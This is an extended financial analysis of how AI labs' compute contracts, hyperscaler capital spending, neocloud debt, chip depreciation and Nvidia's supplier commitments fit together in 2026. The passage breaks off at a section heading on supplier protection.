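Anthropic had $132 billion of cash and short-term investments, most of it from investors, and $14.8 billion of unused credit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that the company had raised about $141 billion and spent very little of it, since it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

Anthropic then raised more by selling shares to the public. In a filing on 17 November, it expected a price of $70 to $78 a share (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It set the price at $83, and the shares opened on Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes fell to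 seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, passing the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

Existing shareholders were selling about 3% of the shares in the planned offering. If that proportion held, Anthropic received roughly $79 billion before fees, which would bring its cash and investments to about $211 billion. With that money, it could meet its commitments until about spring 2030 if revenue stayed at $67.8 billion a year, its other costs stayed at about $23 billion a year, and it signed no new contracts, ended none early and raised no more money. Under these assumptions, it would use up about $26 billion in the first year and about $72 billion a year after that. If revenue instead fell by half and stayed there, the money would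 run out in early 2029.

In practice, Anthropic would cut costs long before then, starting with its SpaceXAI contract and its own research. The estimate still suggests that its suppliers are unlikely to lose payments soon after AI use falls. But Anthropic could change its decisions about new contracts within weeks, and chip makers depend on new contracts for growth.

Some of Anthropic's other funding is less dependable. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but it can defer the part tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, also offers Anthropic up to $42 billion of financing for its chip rent, at 9% interest (Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026)).

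### Planning for low growth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

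A standard model from operations research, the newsvendor problem, shows how cautious this is. A newsvendor has to order papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let *u* be the profit lost on each unit of demand the seller cannot meet, and *o* the loss on each unit left unsold. The most profitable order is the quantity that demand will stay below with probability

u / (u + o)

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. Each dollar of computing it needed but didn't have would thus have lost it $5.80 in profit, and each dollar of computing it bought but didn't use would have lost it $1. The formula gives 5.8 / (5.8 + 1), or about 0.85, so a company that cared only about its expected profit would plan for the 85th percentile of demand. In this model, planning for the 10th percentile makes sense only if an unused unit of computing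 costs the company nine times as much as a missing one.

The difference is reasonable. A newsvendor with unsold papers loses a day's profit, but a lab that cannot pay for a ten-year contract may go out of business. Labs can also cover part of a shortage with short-term rentals, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, which lowers the cost of ordering too little. Most of Anthropic's computing goes to research, which earns nothing directly. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was only $1.72 per dollar spent on all its computing, for which the same formula gives the 42nd percentile.

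Outsiders cannot tell how safe the rule has made Anthropic, because the company does not publish the forecast. Amodei also described the rule before Anthropic signed most of its present commitments. AIStockWire counted $245 billion of contracts that Anthropic signed or amended after June 2026 alone. A year of very fast growth presumably raised the low case along with the others. To keep computing costs at 58% of revenue between late 2027 and the end of 2030, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its third-quarter rate. Revenue would have to grow about 50% a year until the middle of the period, which is far slower than its recent growth but still very fast for a company of its size. Anthropic told investors that it expects its growth rate to decline and that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments.

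### OpenAI

OpenAI is still a private company and has made no public filing of its own, so its position is much harder to judge. Its revenue has presumably grown a good deal since 2025, when it was $13.07 billion, but the company has published no accounts that would show by how much. Its contracts are better known because its suppliers have to describe them to their own shareholders. AIStockWire adds them up to $730.4 billion:

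| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | Cancellation terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300 billion | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | about $138 billion | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | OpenAI can cancel part |

The Amazon figure is the $248 billion that AIStockWire lists for Amazon across both labs, minus Anthropic's $110 billion. All amounts are face values, and some may be maximums.

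OpenAI's commitments are about 56 times its 2025 revenue. Anthropic's contracts in the same tally, which leaves out data-centre leases, total $671.5 billion, about ten times its annualised third-quarter revenue. OpenAI would need revenue of about $73 billion a year to reach the same ratio. When OpenAI's contract with Oracle became public in 2025, press reports said it would last about five years from 2027, which would mean paying Oracle about $60 billion a year.

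OpenAI therefore depends more on its investors. SoftBank, the Japanese technology group and one of the largest of these investors, has put $54.6 billion into the company and values that stake at $99.6 billion, according to Second Order's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). If investors became less willing to invest, OpenAI might have to reduce its computing even while its revenue was growing. Chip makers' investments in the labs add to this dependence on outside money.

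OpenAI was still adding to its commitments in November 2026, when it agreed to take 457 megawatts of computing capacity over six years from TensorWave, a neocloud that uses AMD's chips (Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Companies measure capacity in megawatts, the power a site can supply, because power often limits how many chips they can run. In the same week Oracle raised $20 billion and announced that its OpenAI contract was fully funded, adding that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong" (Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle's money can pay for building the capacity, but Oracle also needs OpenAI to pay the rent for years afterwards.

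### Contracts that change or end

Anthropic's main renegotiations in 2026 increased its spending commitments. Its minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion in the October prospectus to $121.3 billion a week later, and its deal with SpaceXAI grew from $1.25 billion a month to a planned $3.1 billion a month.

In recent months Microsoft has been turning off computing capacity that it rented from Oracle, after declining to renew the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026) explained that the agreement dated from 2023 and covered Nvidia hardware that has since become outdated, and that Microsoft's newer agreements will probably continue. Microsoft was replacing old capacity while it was short of new chips, so its decision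 is weak evidence about demand for AI. But it does show that take-or-pay terms still leave a risk with the cloud company, which has to find another use for ageing chips if the customer lets the contract run out.

The largest contracts have not yet involved a customer that could not pay. A minimum commitment gives the cloud company a legal right to the money, but it can collect only if the customer can pay. In a US bankruptcy, the customer can usually reject a contract it no longer wants, leaving the cloud company to claim damages alongside the other creditors. The cloud company would often do better to accept lower payments over a longer period, particularly if it could not rent the chips to anyone else.

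A cloud company's bargaining position therefore depends on how scarce computing is. When chips are scarce, it can let a struggling customer go and rent the same machines to another. Amazon has said that AWS's capacity is sold out into 2028. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, sees limited near-term risk to the large clouds from their contracts with OpenAI. He sees more risk to companies that mainly rent out computing, because they rely on expensive loans and continued demand for their capacity (EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026)). He expects these companies to come under pressure if the shortage eases. A shortfall at OpenAI or Anthropic could itself ease the shortage, since the two labs are among the largest buyers of computing.

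### How much of the clouds' backlog rests on two customers

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of signed computing contracts in AIStockWire's tally. Microsoft is the third-largest buyer, at $70.9 billion, followed by Meta at $65.2 billion. The tally covers only large AI contracts that companies have disclosed, so it overstates the two labs' share of the whole cloud business. Each cloud company's own backlog is a better measure of that share because it includes ordinary customers such as banks, shops and governments.

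| Cloud company | Total backlog | OpenAI | Anthropic | Approximate share from the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $578 billion, September 2026 | $138 billion | $110 billion | 43% |
| Google Cloud | $514 billion, as reported in October 2026 | No figure disclosed | $121 billion | 24% |
| Microsoft | $625 billion, December 2025 | about 45% of the total | $45 billion | about half |
| Oracle | $523 billion, November 2025 | about $300 billion | No figure disclosed | 57% |

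The shares are rough. The Microsoft and Oracle totals come from the companies' own results and are about a year old, while the contract values are recent. The contract values also include computing that the labs have already used and paid for, so Amazon's 43% is probably a little too high. Google's share could grow because the $121 billion excludes Anthropic's plan to buy up to $150 billion of further TPU capacity, some of which Google will supply.

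Amazon and Microsoft have large contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic, which protects them if customers switch from one lab's models to the other's. If businesses moved from ChatGPT to Claude, Amazon could lose some of OpenAI's spending and gain some of Anthropic's. Oracle lacks this protection because a single contract makes up more than half of its backlog. None of the three would be protected if businesses cut their AI spending overall, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to many of the same customers and would both need less new computing at the same time.

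## How cloud companies decide how many chips to buy

A cloud company needs chips for the AI labs it has signed contracts with, for other customers who rent computing, and for its own products. It forecasts all three together because the same machines can usually serve any of them. Contracts cover only part of this demand. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported a backlog of $678 billion, including ordinary software subscriptions, and expected to deliver about 30% of it within twelve months. That is roughly $200 billion, compared with revenue of $331 billion in the year just ended. Managers have to estimate the rest of the demand from past use, sales talks and their own plans. Microsoft's plans include Copilot, an AI assistant that had more than 30 million paid users at the time.

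The forecast leads to an order through simple arithmetic:

chips to order = chips needed at a future date − chips in service + chips retired before then

A company that has a million chips, expects to need 1.5 million next year, and plans to retire 100,000 would order 600,000. If it lowered its forecast to 1.3 million, it would order 400,000, so a 13% cut in the forecast would reduce the order by a third.

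Efficiency gains also change how many chips a company expects to need. Microsoft quadrupled the amount of Copilot work its machines could handle in the first half of 2026. Such gains do not reduce chip orders during a shortage. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the company quickly sold any capacity its engineers freed up. The same gains would reduce orders if customers were no longer waiting for capacity.

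Power sets an upper limit. If a site can draw 100 megawatts and each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the site can hold 50,000 chips, however many the company would like. (Both numbers are illustrative.)

### Power first, chips last

Cloud companies start with land and electricity, because a connection to the grid can take several years. Construction usually takes another year or two. They order the servers last, when they know more about demand and can choose a newer chip. The early commitments can come years before a site is ready. According to Fitzgerald, Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of its data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, or about $8 billion, and to start renting the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029.

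On the July call, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry built too much. Hood answered that chips have relatively short lead times, so the company could slow its purchases. She called this the ability to "late bind some of the more expensive components". She also said land and construction were quite flexible, since Microsoft can delay a building or fill it with servers in stages. Chief executive Satya Nadella added that everyone in the industry was reading a book about 1873, when a boom in American railway building ended in a financial crash.

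| Spending | When the company commits | Expected life | What it can do if demand weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Several years before use | Decades | Leave the site empty, but still pay for any power it has contracted for |
| Buildings | One to two years before use | 7 to 40 years at Alphabet | Delay construction, but not escape a signed lease |
| Servers, chips and networking | Months to a year or more before use | About six years at Alphabet | Order less for later quarters, and try to postpone deliveries already due |

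Companies can cut very little of this spending within a quarter, because suppliers have already made most of the hardware due for delivery. They can quickly change the next set of orders, which is the largest part of the budget. About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure, or up to $33 billion, went on servers and networking equipment. At Microsoft, servers and chips rose from about two-thirds of capex in the June quarter to three-quarters in the September quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

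This mix makes hardware suppliers more exposed to spending cuts than builders are. If Microsoft wanted to cut its quarterly capex of $45.2 billion by 20% and still finish its data centres on time, it would have to buy 27% fewer servers and chips. Hood's answer was meant to reassure shareholders, but Microsoft's flexibility would mean lower sales for its suppliers.

Some cloud companies also try to avoid owning chips for longer than customers have agreed to pay for them. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that it was buying short-lived equipment to match the length of its customer contracts, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. If the customer pays, a matched contract protects Microsoft from a fall in demand until the contract ends, but it does not guarantee the chip maker another order.

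### Alphabet's purchase commitments

Late ordering works only if a supplier will keep capacity free for the buyer, and in 2026 few suppliers had any to spare. Alphabet has therefore signed long agreements. At the end of September it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). They cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights, so only part of the money will reach hardware suppliers. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, said the agreements also secure inventory. That includes TPU systems that Google sells to other companies. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of the year.

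The commitments equal about four and a half years of capex at the 2026 rate. Alphabet had a further $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not started, and $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, which it will owe only if those companies fail to pay. Alphabet's customers had signed contracts worth $567.7 billion. Alphabet has committed far more than that to its suppliers, though its search and advertising businesses will use some of what it has agreed to buy.

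This reduces the flexibility that Hood described. A company with a multi-year agreement might be able to postpone deliveries or swap products, but only with the supplier's consent. The agreements give chip makers some protection against sudden cuts in orders, at least while customers want to stay on good terms for the next generation of chips.

### How the 2026 plans changed

Companies give investors a forecast of the year's capex, known as guidance, and revise it every quarter. Fitzgerald tracked the four largest spenders through 2026:

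| Forecast as of | Microsoft | Meta | Alphabet | Amazon | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $115–135 billion | $175–185 billion | $200 billion | $640 billion or more |
| July | $175 billion | $130–145 billion | $195–205 billion | $220 billion | $720–745 billion |
| October | $170 billion | $135–145 billion | $195–205 billion | $220 billion | $720–740 billion |

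The four companies' planned spending was already very high in January. Alphabet, for example, planned to spend about twice the roughly $90 billion it spent in 2025. By October the four had raised the total by at least $80 billion, but the number of chips they planned to buy may not have risen as much, because components had become more expensive. Hood cited higher component prices in July and the rising cost of memory and storage in October.

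Microsoft's figure also depends on how accountants classify leases. Under American rules, a lease that covers most of an asset's remaining life (many companies use 75%) is a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capex. A shorter one is an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out. In July Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease on a new building went from covering 100% of the building's assumed life to covering 60%, so it dropped out of capex. Hood said Microsoft's investment plans for 2026 were otherwise unchanged and the reclassification brought the forecast to about $175 billion.

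The $5 billion cut in October came from late deliveries. Microsoft rents some of its AI chips from other cloud companies, and suppliers pushed some of those contracts into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Microsoft counts equipment rented under finance leases as capex, so the delay lowered the figure. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood told analysts, according to Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026). Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in the quarter, which supports her account.

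IREN, a neocloud, was probably one of the suppliers. It delayed its target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue from the end of 2026 to January 2027, possibly February, and said that a customer had revised the design. CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment in capacity it was taking from IREN. A cloud company's capex can therefore fall even in a quarter when it wants more chips.

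The 2026 guidance still relied on very high spending in the fourth quarter. To reach its range, Meta had to spend $49–59 billion that quarter, after $34.9 billion in the third. Alphabet had to spend $63–73 billion, after $51.4 billion. Further delays could push some of this spending into 2027.

The companies gave no spending figures for 2027, but Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more", Alphabet expected a significant increase, and Microsoft expected its capex to grow faster in the first half of the year. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, about 37% more than in 2026. That growth would be much slower than the 84% that the four companies recorded in the third quarter of 2026.

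### Paying for the chips

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for chips out of their own profits. But the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash they bring in minus their capex, fell from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Fitzgerald. Most of the fall came in the last quarter, as the total was still $150.6 billion in the year to June 2026.

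Amazon's position is the weakest. Its free cash flow over twelve months fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, when it spent 121% of its $42.3 billion in operating cash flow on capex (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet's free cash flow would have been negative even without the $5.2 billion European fine it paid that quarter. Meta's was also negative in the quarter, while Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027.

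If capex rose from about $730 billion to $1 trillion, the extra $270 billion would be more than four times the companies' remaining free cash flow. Profit growth would cover some of the increase, and investors would have to supply much of the rest.

The companies have already begun to raise outside financing. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, and bought back none of its own stock. Meta launched a $35 billion share sale in October and planned a $60 billion programme to follow, Second Order reported. Even Microsoft will seek additional financing when it sees fit, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in remarks reported by 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*.

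Selling bonds and selling shares affect a company's chip purchases differently. Bondholders expect fixed payments, which the largest cloud companies can easily afford for now. New shares need no repayment, but they reduce existing shareholders' portion of the company, and if the share price falls, the company must sell more of them to raise the same amount. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its third-quarter results, partly because growth in search revenue had slowed. A company that sells shares to pay for data centres has to consider such reactions, even if its cloud customers want more capacity.

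Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could return to positive free cash flow by cutting capex, since their older businesses remain very profitable. But those cuts would reduce chip makers' sales.

### Neoclouds and their lenders

Neoclouds have no large older business to support them. They buy chips mainly with borrowed money, and lenders usually want them to have a customer before they lend.

A typical loan starts with a contract in which a customer such as Microsoft agrees to rent a set number of chips for several years and to pay for them whether or not it uses them. The neocloud places the contract in a separate subsidiary, which will also own the chips. Lenders then advance most of the purchase price as the hardware arrives. The subsidiary uses the customer's payments to cover its running costs, interest and part of the loan principal, and passes the rest to the neocloud. The loan should be repaid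 by about the time the contract ends. If the customer stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and sell them, but other owners would probably be selling theirs at the same time.

CoreWeave, the largest of the American neoclouds, helped to establish this kind of borrowing. Its prospectus of March 2025 and a later company announcement give the terms of three loans:

| Date | Size | Interest above the benchmark rate |
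|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | $2.3 billion | 9.62 percentage points |
| May 2024 | $7.6 billion | 6 percentage points |
| July 2025 | $2.6 billion, for a contract with OpenAI | 4 percentage points |

Lenders became much more comfortable with these loans in two years, but the debt is still a heavy burden. In the third quarter of 2025 CoreWeave made an operating profit of $52 million on revenue of $1.36 billion, and paid $311 million in interest. In February 2026 it planned to spend $30–35 billion on capex that year and expected revenue of $12–13 billion. Even if it had spent all that revenue on capex, it would have needed at least $17 billion from lenders, shareholders and customers who pay in advance.

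An example shows how lenders influence the number of chips a neocloud can buy. Suppose that $100 million of servers earn $30 million a year after running costs, under a four-year contract, and that lenders require this income to be 1.3 times the yearly loan payment. The payment can then be at most $23.1 million. The present value of four such payments gives the largest loan:

largest loan = yearly payment × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−4) / *r*

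At an interest rate *r* of 6%, the neocloud can borrow about $80 million to buy $100 million of servers and needs $20 million of its own. At 10% it can borrow only $73 million and needs $27 million. If it has only $20 million, it can buy about $74 million of servers at the higher rate, which cuts its chip order by about a quarter even though its customers want as much computing as before.

A neocloud may be unable to borrow without a new contract. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so its decisions matter greatly to lenders. In November 2026 Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Microsoft was reviewing its neocloud suppliers, which include CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and IREN. CNBC's sources said Microsoft had not decided which to stop using, and Microsoft did not confirm the review. If Microsoft moved the same work to its own data centres, it would buy more chips itself, and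 total chip purchases might hardly change. If it wanted less capacity, neoclouds would lose its business and the loans its contracts support.

### How long a chip lasts

The profit a cloud company reports depends on how many years it expects to use its chips, known as their useful life. The part of the price that it charges against each year's profit is called depreciation, and the usual method charges the same amount every year:

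yearly depreciation = purchase price / useful life

(This ignores any resale value.) A longer life does not change the cash the company has spent, but it raises profit in the early years and lowers it later. Suppose that a company starts buying $120 billion of servers every year, somewhat less than Alphabet's pace in the third quarter of 2026:

| Year | Depreciation with a four-year life | Depreciation with a six-year life | Extra profit before tax from the longer life |
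|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | $60 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 4 | $120 billion | $80 billion | $40 billion |
| 6 | $120 billion | $120 billion | none |

If a company buys the same amount of chips each year, the boost to profit from spreading their cost over several years disappears by the sixth year. The boost persists if purchases keep growing, because many of the company's chips are new and it has expensed little of their cost. Alphabet's capex grew 114% in the year to the third quarter, but its depreciation grew 49%, to $8.4 billion, so much of the cost of recent purchases has yet to be deducted from its profits.

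Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that the hyperscalers were depreciating their chips over too many years. Nvidia now releases new chips roughly every year, and Burry thought two to three years was more realistic. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers choose four to six years because the chips last that long in use. CoreWeave, which uses six years, said its Nvidia A100 chips, a design from 2020, were all rented out. It had also rented a batch of chips from 2022 to a new customer at 95% of the original price.

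The companies disagree about how long servers last. In January 2025 Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. The same month, Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years, which reduced its expected 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion.

Both sides can point to real examples, because how long a chip is worth running depends on demand. An owner gains by running an old chip as long as its rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep, even if a new chip is several times faster. In a shortage, that can be many years. But if the owner is short of power, an old chip takes up electricity that a new one could use to earn much more. Microsoft gave up Nvidia capacity that it had rented from Oracle since 2023, even though it was short of chips. Evidence from 2025 and 2026,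 when customers were waiting for computing, is therefore a poor guide to what a five-year-old chip would earn in a weaker market.

Short chip lifespans can benefit chip makers, because owners who replace their chips every four years buy 50% more each year than owners who replace a fleet of the same size every six. But a sudden cut in the expected lifespan would hurt chip makers. If a cloud company concluded that its chips would last four years instead of six, it would have to depreciate their remaining cost over fewer years, and its profits would fall just as it was asking investors to pay for more chips. Chips would also be worth less as collateral, so lenders to neoclouds would probably lend less against the next order.

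## How chip orders reach foundries and memory makers

Nvidia's suppliers start making parts for an AI server most of a year before a cloud company receives it. Nvidia buys manufacturing from TSMC, memory from three others, and assembly from another group of companies.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which began shipping in 2026, is a rack of servers with 72 Rubin AI chips. Each chip combines two large processor dies (a die is a single piece of patterned silicon) with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. TSMC makes the processor dies on silicon discs called wafers, printing and etching the circuits layer by layer in more than a thousand steps. A wafer holds about 60 dies of this size, so one rack needs about two and a half wafers, plus extra to replace faulty dies.

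SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. They produce ordinary memory chips, thin them, drill connections through them and stack them, usually twelve high, on a base die that communicates with the processor. A rack needs 576 of these stacks. TSMC then mounts the processors and memory side by side on a slice of silicon with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the packaged chips into servers and racks, and test them.

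These are rough industry norms for each step:

| Step | Main companies | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC | 4–5 months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 6 months |
| Advanced packaging and testing | TSMC and subcontractors | 1–2 months |
| Server and rack assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | 1–2 months |
| A new lithography machine | ASML | 12–18 months |
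| A new chip factory | TSMC and the memory makers | 2–3 years |

Processors and memory can be made at the same time, but memory takes longer, so a rack takes eight to ten months from the start of memory production. For a rack due at the end of December 2027, a memory maker would have to start around the end of February. The processors and memory would have to be ready by the end of August, and the packaged chips by the end of October. The wait can be longer if a supplier's production is already full.

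A shortage of any one part holds up all the others:

finished chips = the smallest of (processor dies ÷ 2, memory stacks ÷ 8, packaging slots)

If Nvidia had enough processor dies for a million Rubin chips but enough memory for only 900,000, a tenth of the dies would sit unused. Nvidia therefore has to secure every part in matching quantities, and it has the most reason to commit early to buying the scarcest parts.

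### Why Nvidia orders before its customers do

A cloud company that orders six months ahead expects delivery sooner than Nvidia's suppliers could make the parts from scratch, so Nvidia has to order from them based on a forecast. It builds this forecast largely from what customers tell it about their plans. In August 2026, Nvidia also published a growth forecast for the following fiscal year, which Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said it had never done before. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, based that outlook on customers' own forecasts (Fortune, 2026).

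Customers' forecasts are much weaker commitments than contracts. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported only $3.2 billion of undelivered revenue from contracts longer than one year, almost all of it for goods or services that customers had already paid for. That figure excludes orders for delivery within a year, which are probably very large. Customers had also paid $2.8 billion in advance, up from $160 million in January. But at the same date Nvidia had promised its suppliers $279 billion, much of it for deliveries in 2028.

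Nvidia's profit margins make it worth risking excess supply. With a gross margin of about 75%, it sells $1 of parts and manufacturing for $4. Each $1 of supply it fails to order when demand is there costs it $3 in profit, while each $1 it orders but can't sell costs it at most $1. Under the newsvendor formula, it should order enough to meet demand in 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, of possible outcomes. Anthropic, by contrast, plans for revenue near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Both policies can be sensible, but chip orders may then assume much higher AI demand than the labs assume when making their own commitments.

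### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia's supply commitments grew nearly eightfold in the year to October 2026, while its quarterly revenue doubled. The table compares the commitments with Nvidia's cost of sales, which is mostly what it pays to have its products made. The October 2025 commitments come from the wiki page *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, the January figures from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* and the latest commitments from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

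| Quarter to | Supply commitments | Cost of sales in the quarter | Quarters of sales covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $17.0 billion | 5.6 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

At the October rate of sales, Nvidia had therefore committed to buy more than three years of supplies.

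Most of the increase was for memory. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* (정, 2026), an August report from the Korean news agency Yonhap, attributed the $279 billion mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Nvidia described it as "primarily memory and manufacturing facilities". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* also named memory as the main cause, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. The article put the quarter's rise at almost $250 billion, but by Nvidia's own figures the increase was $160 billion.

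Some published totals are larger because they include inventory, meaning goods Nvidia already owns. Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026), for example, added April's $25.8 billion of inventory to the $119 billion of commitments. The July accounts allow a fuller breakdown:

| Item at 26 July 2026 | Amount | Change since January |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity commitments | $279 billion | +$184 billion |
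| Inventory: raw materials | $11.3 billion | +$7.5 billion |
| Inventory: work in process | $13.4 billion | +$4.6 billion |
| Inventory: finished goods | $6.9 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| Prepayments to suppliers | At most about $13 billion | Not separately reported |

Nvidia had $3.4 billion of prepaid expenses and other current assets and $15.7 billion of other long-term assets, which included $5.8 billion of shares and warrants. Even if everything else was prepayments, Nvidia had paid in advance for less than 5% of what it had agreed to buy, so its suppliers were relying much more on its promises than on its deposits.

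Finished goods inventory fell while raw materials tripled, as one would expect if the company were selling its products quickly and stocking up on scarce parts. But inventory is slow to reflect a drop in demand, since customers who want fewer chips may still accept the ones they have already ordered.

The commitments fall due mainly within two and a half years:

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Commitments due, as of July 2026 |
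|---|---|
| Second half of 2027 (to January 2027) | $92 billion |
| 2028 (to January 2028) | $87 billion |
| 2029 (to January 2029) | $88 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion |

The $92 billion is well above Nvidia's likely cost of sales for the same six months, about $66 billion including its forecast for the quarter to January. Long lead times explain at least part of the gap, because many of the parts arriving in late 2026 will go into systems that Nvidia sells in 2027.

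Nvidia expects those sales to be much larger. In November it raised its forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. It also expected revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, at a gross margin of 71–72%. If that margin lasts, 75% growth would take the cost of sales to about $211 billion in fiscal 2028, and the $390 billion would last a little under two years. The commitments would last much longer if growth disappointed:

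| Revenue growth in fiscal 2028 | Cost of sales that year | How long $390 billion would last |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $211 billion | 1.9 years |
| 30% | $157 billion | 2.5 years |
| 0% | $121 billion | 3.2 years |
| −30% | $85 billion | 4.4 years |

(The calculation starts in late October 2026 and holds sales level after fiscal 2028.)

Nvidia's commitments are reasonable if its forecast is right. If revenue stopped growing, the company would have more than three years of supplies on order while planning to replace its main product every year. Kerravala lists Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028.

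Nvidia can easily pay its suppliers while sales hold up. Its operations generated $74.4 billion in cash after supplier payments in the first half of fiscal 2027. But the $56.6 billion of cash and debt securities it held in July would have covered only a fifth of the commitments. Tom's Hardware reported that before Huang resigned in November, he had apparently begun to question whether the buying strategy was sustainable.

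### Which orders Nvidia could cancel

Nvidia's agreements let suppliers buy materials according to criteria that Nvidia sets. Before it places a firm order, Nvidia can in some cases cancel, reschedule or adjust an agreement, though it may have to pay for the change. Once it has placed the order, it generally has to take the goods, and no other customer can use a wafer that TSMC has begun to process for Rubin.

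Nvidia does not publish how much of the total it can still adjust, but lead times allow a rough estimate. By July, suppliers had probably begun work on most of the $92 billion due by January 2027, a third of the total, because production takes them four to six months. Most of the $175 billion due in fiscal 2028 and 2029 was too far ahead for production to have started, but long-term memory contracts may still oblige Nvidia to buy minimum amounts.

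Postponing or swapping orders would usually be easier than cancelling them. The commitments cover both current and future products, so Nvidia may be able to take a newer kind of memory instead of the kind it first planned to buy. The supplier would lose less than it would from a cancellation, and would keep a very large customer.

In July Nvidia had set aside $2.1 billion for purchases it would probably not need, less than 1% of its commitments and down from $2.7 billion in January. This reserve is based on Nvidia's own sales forecast and would rise quickly if the forecast fell. Earlier downturns have forced Nvidia to write down both inventory and purchase commitments.

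### How suppliers protect themselves

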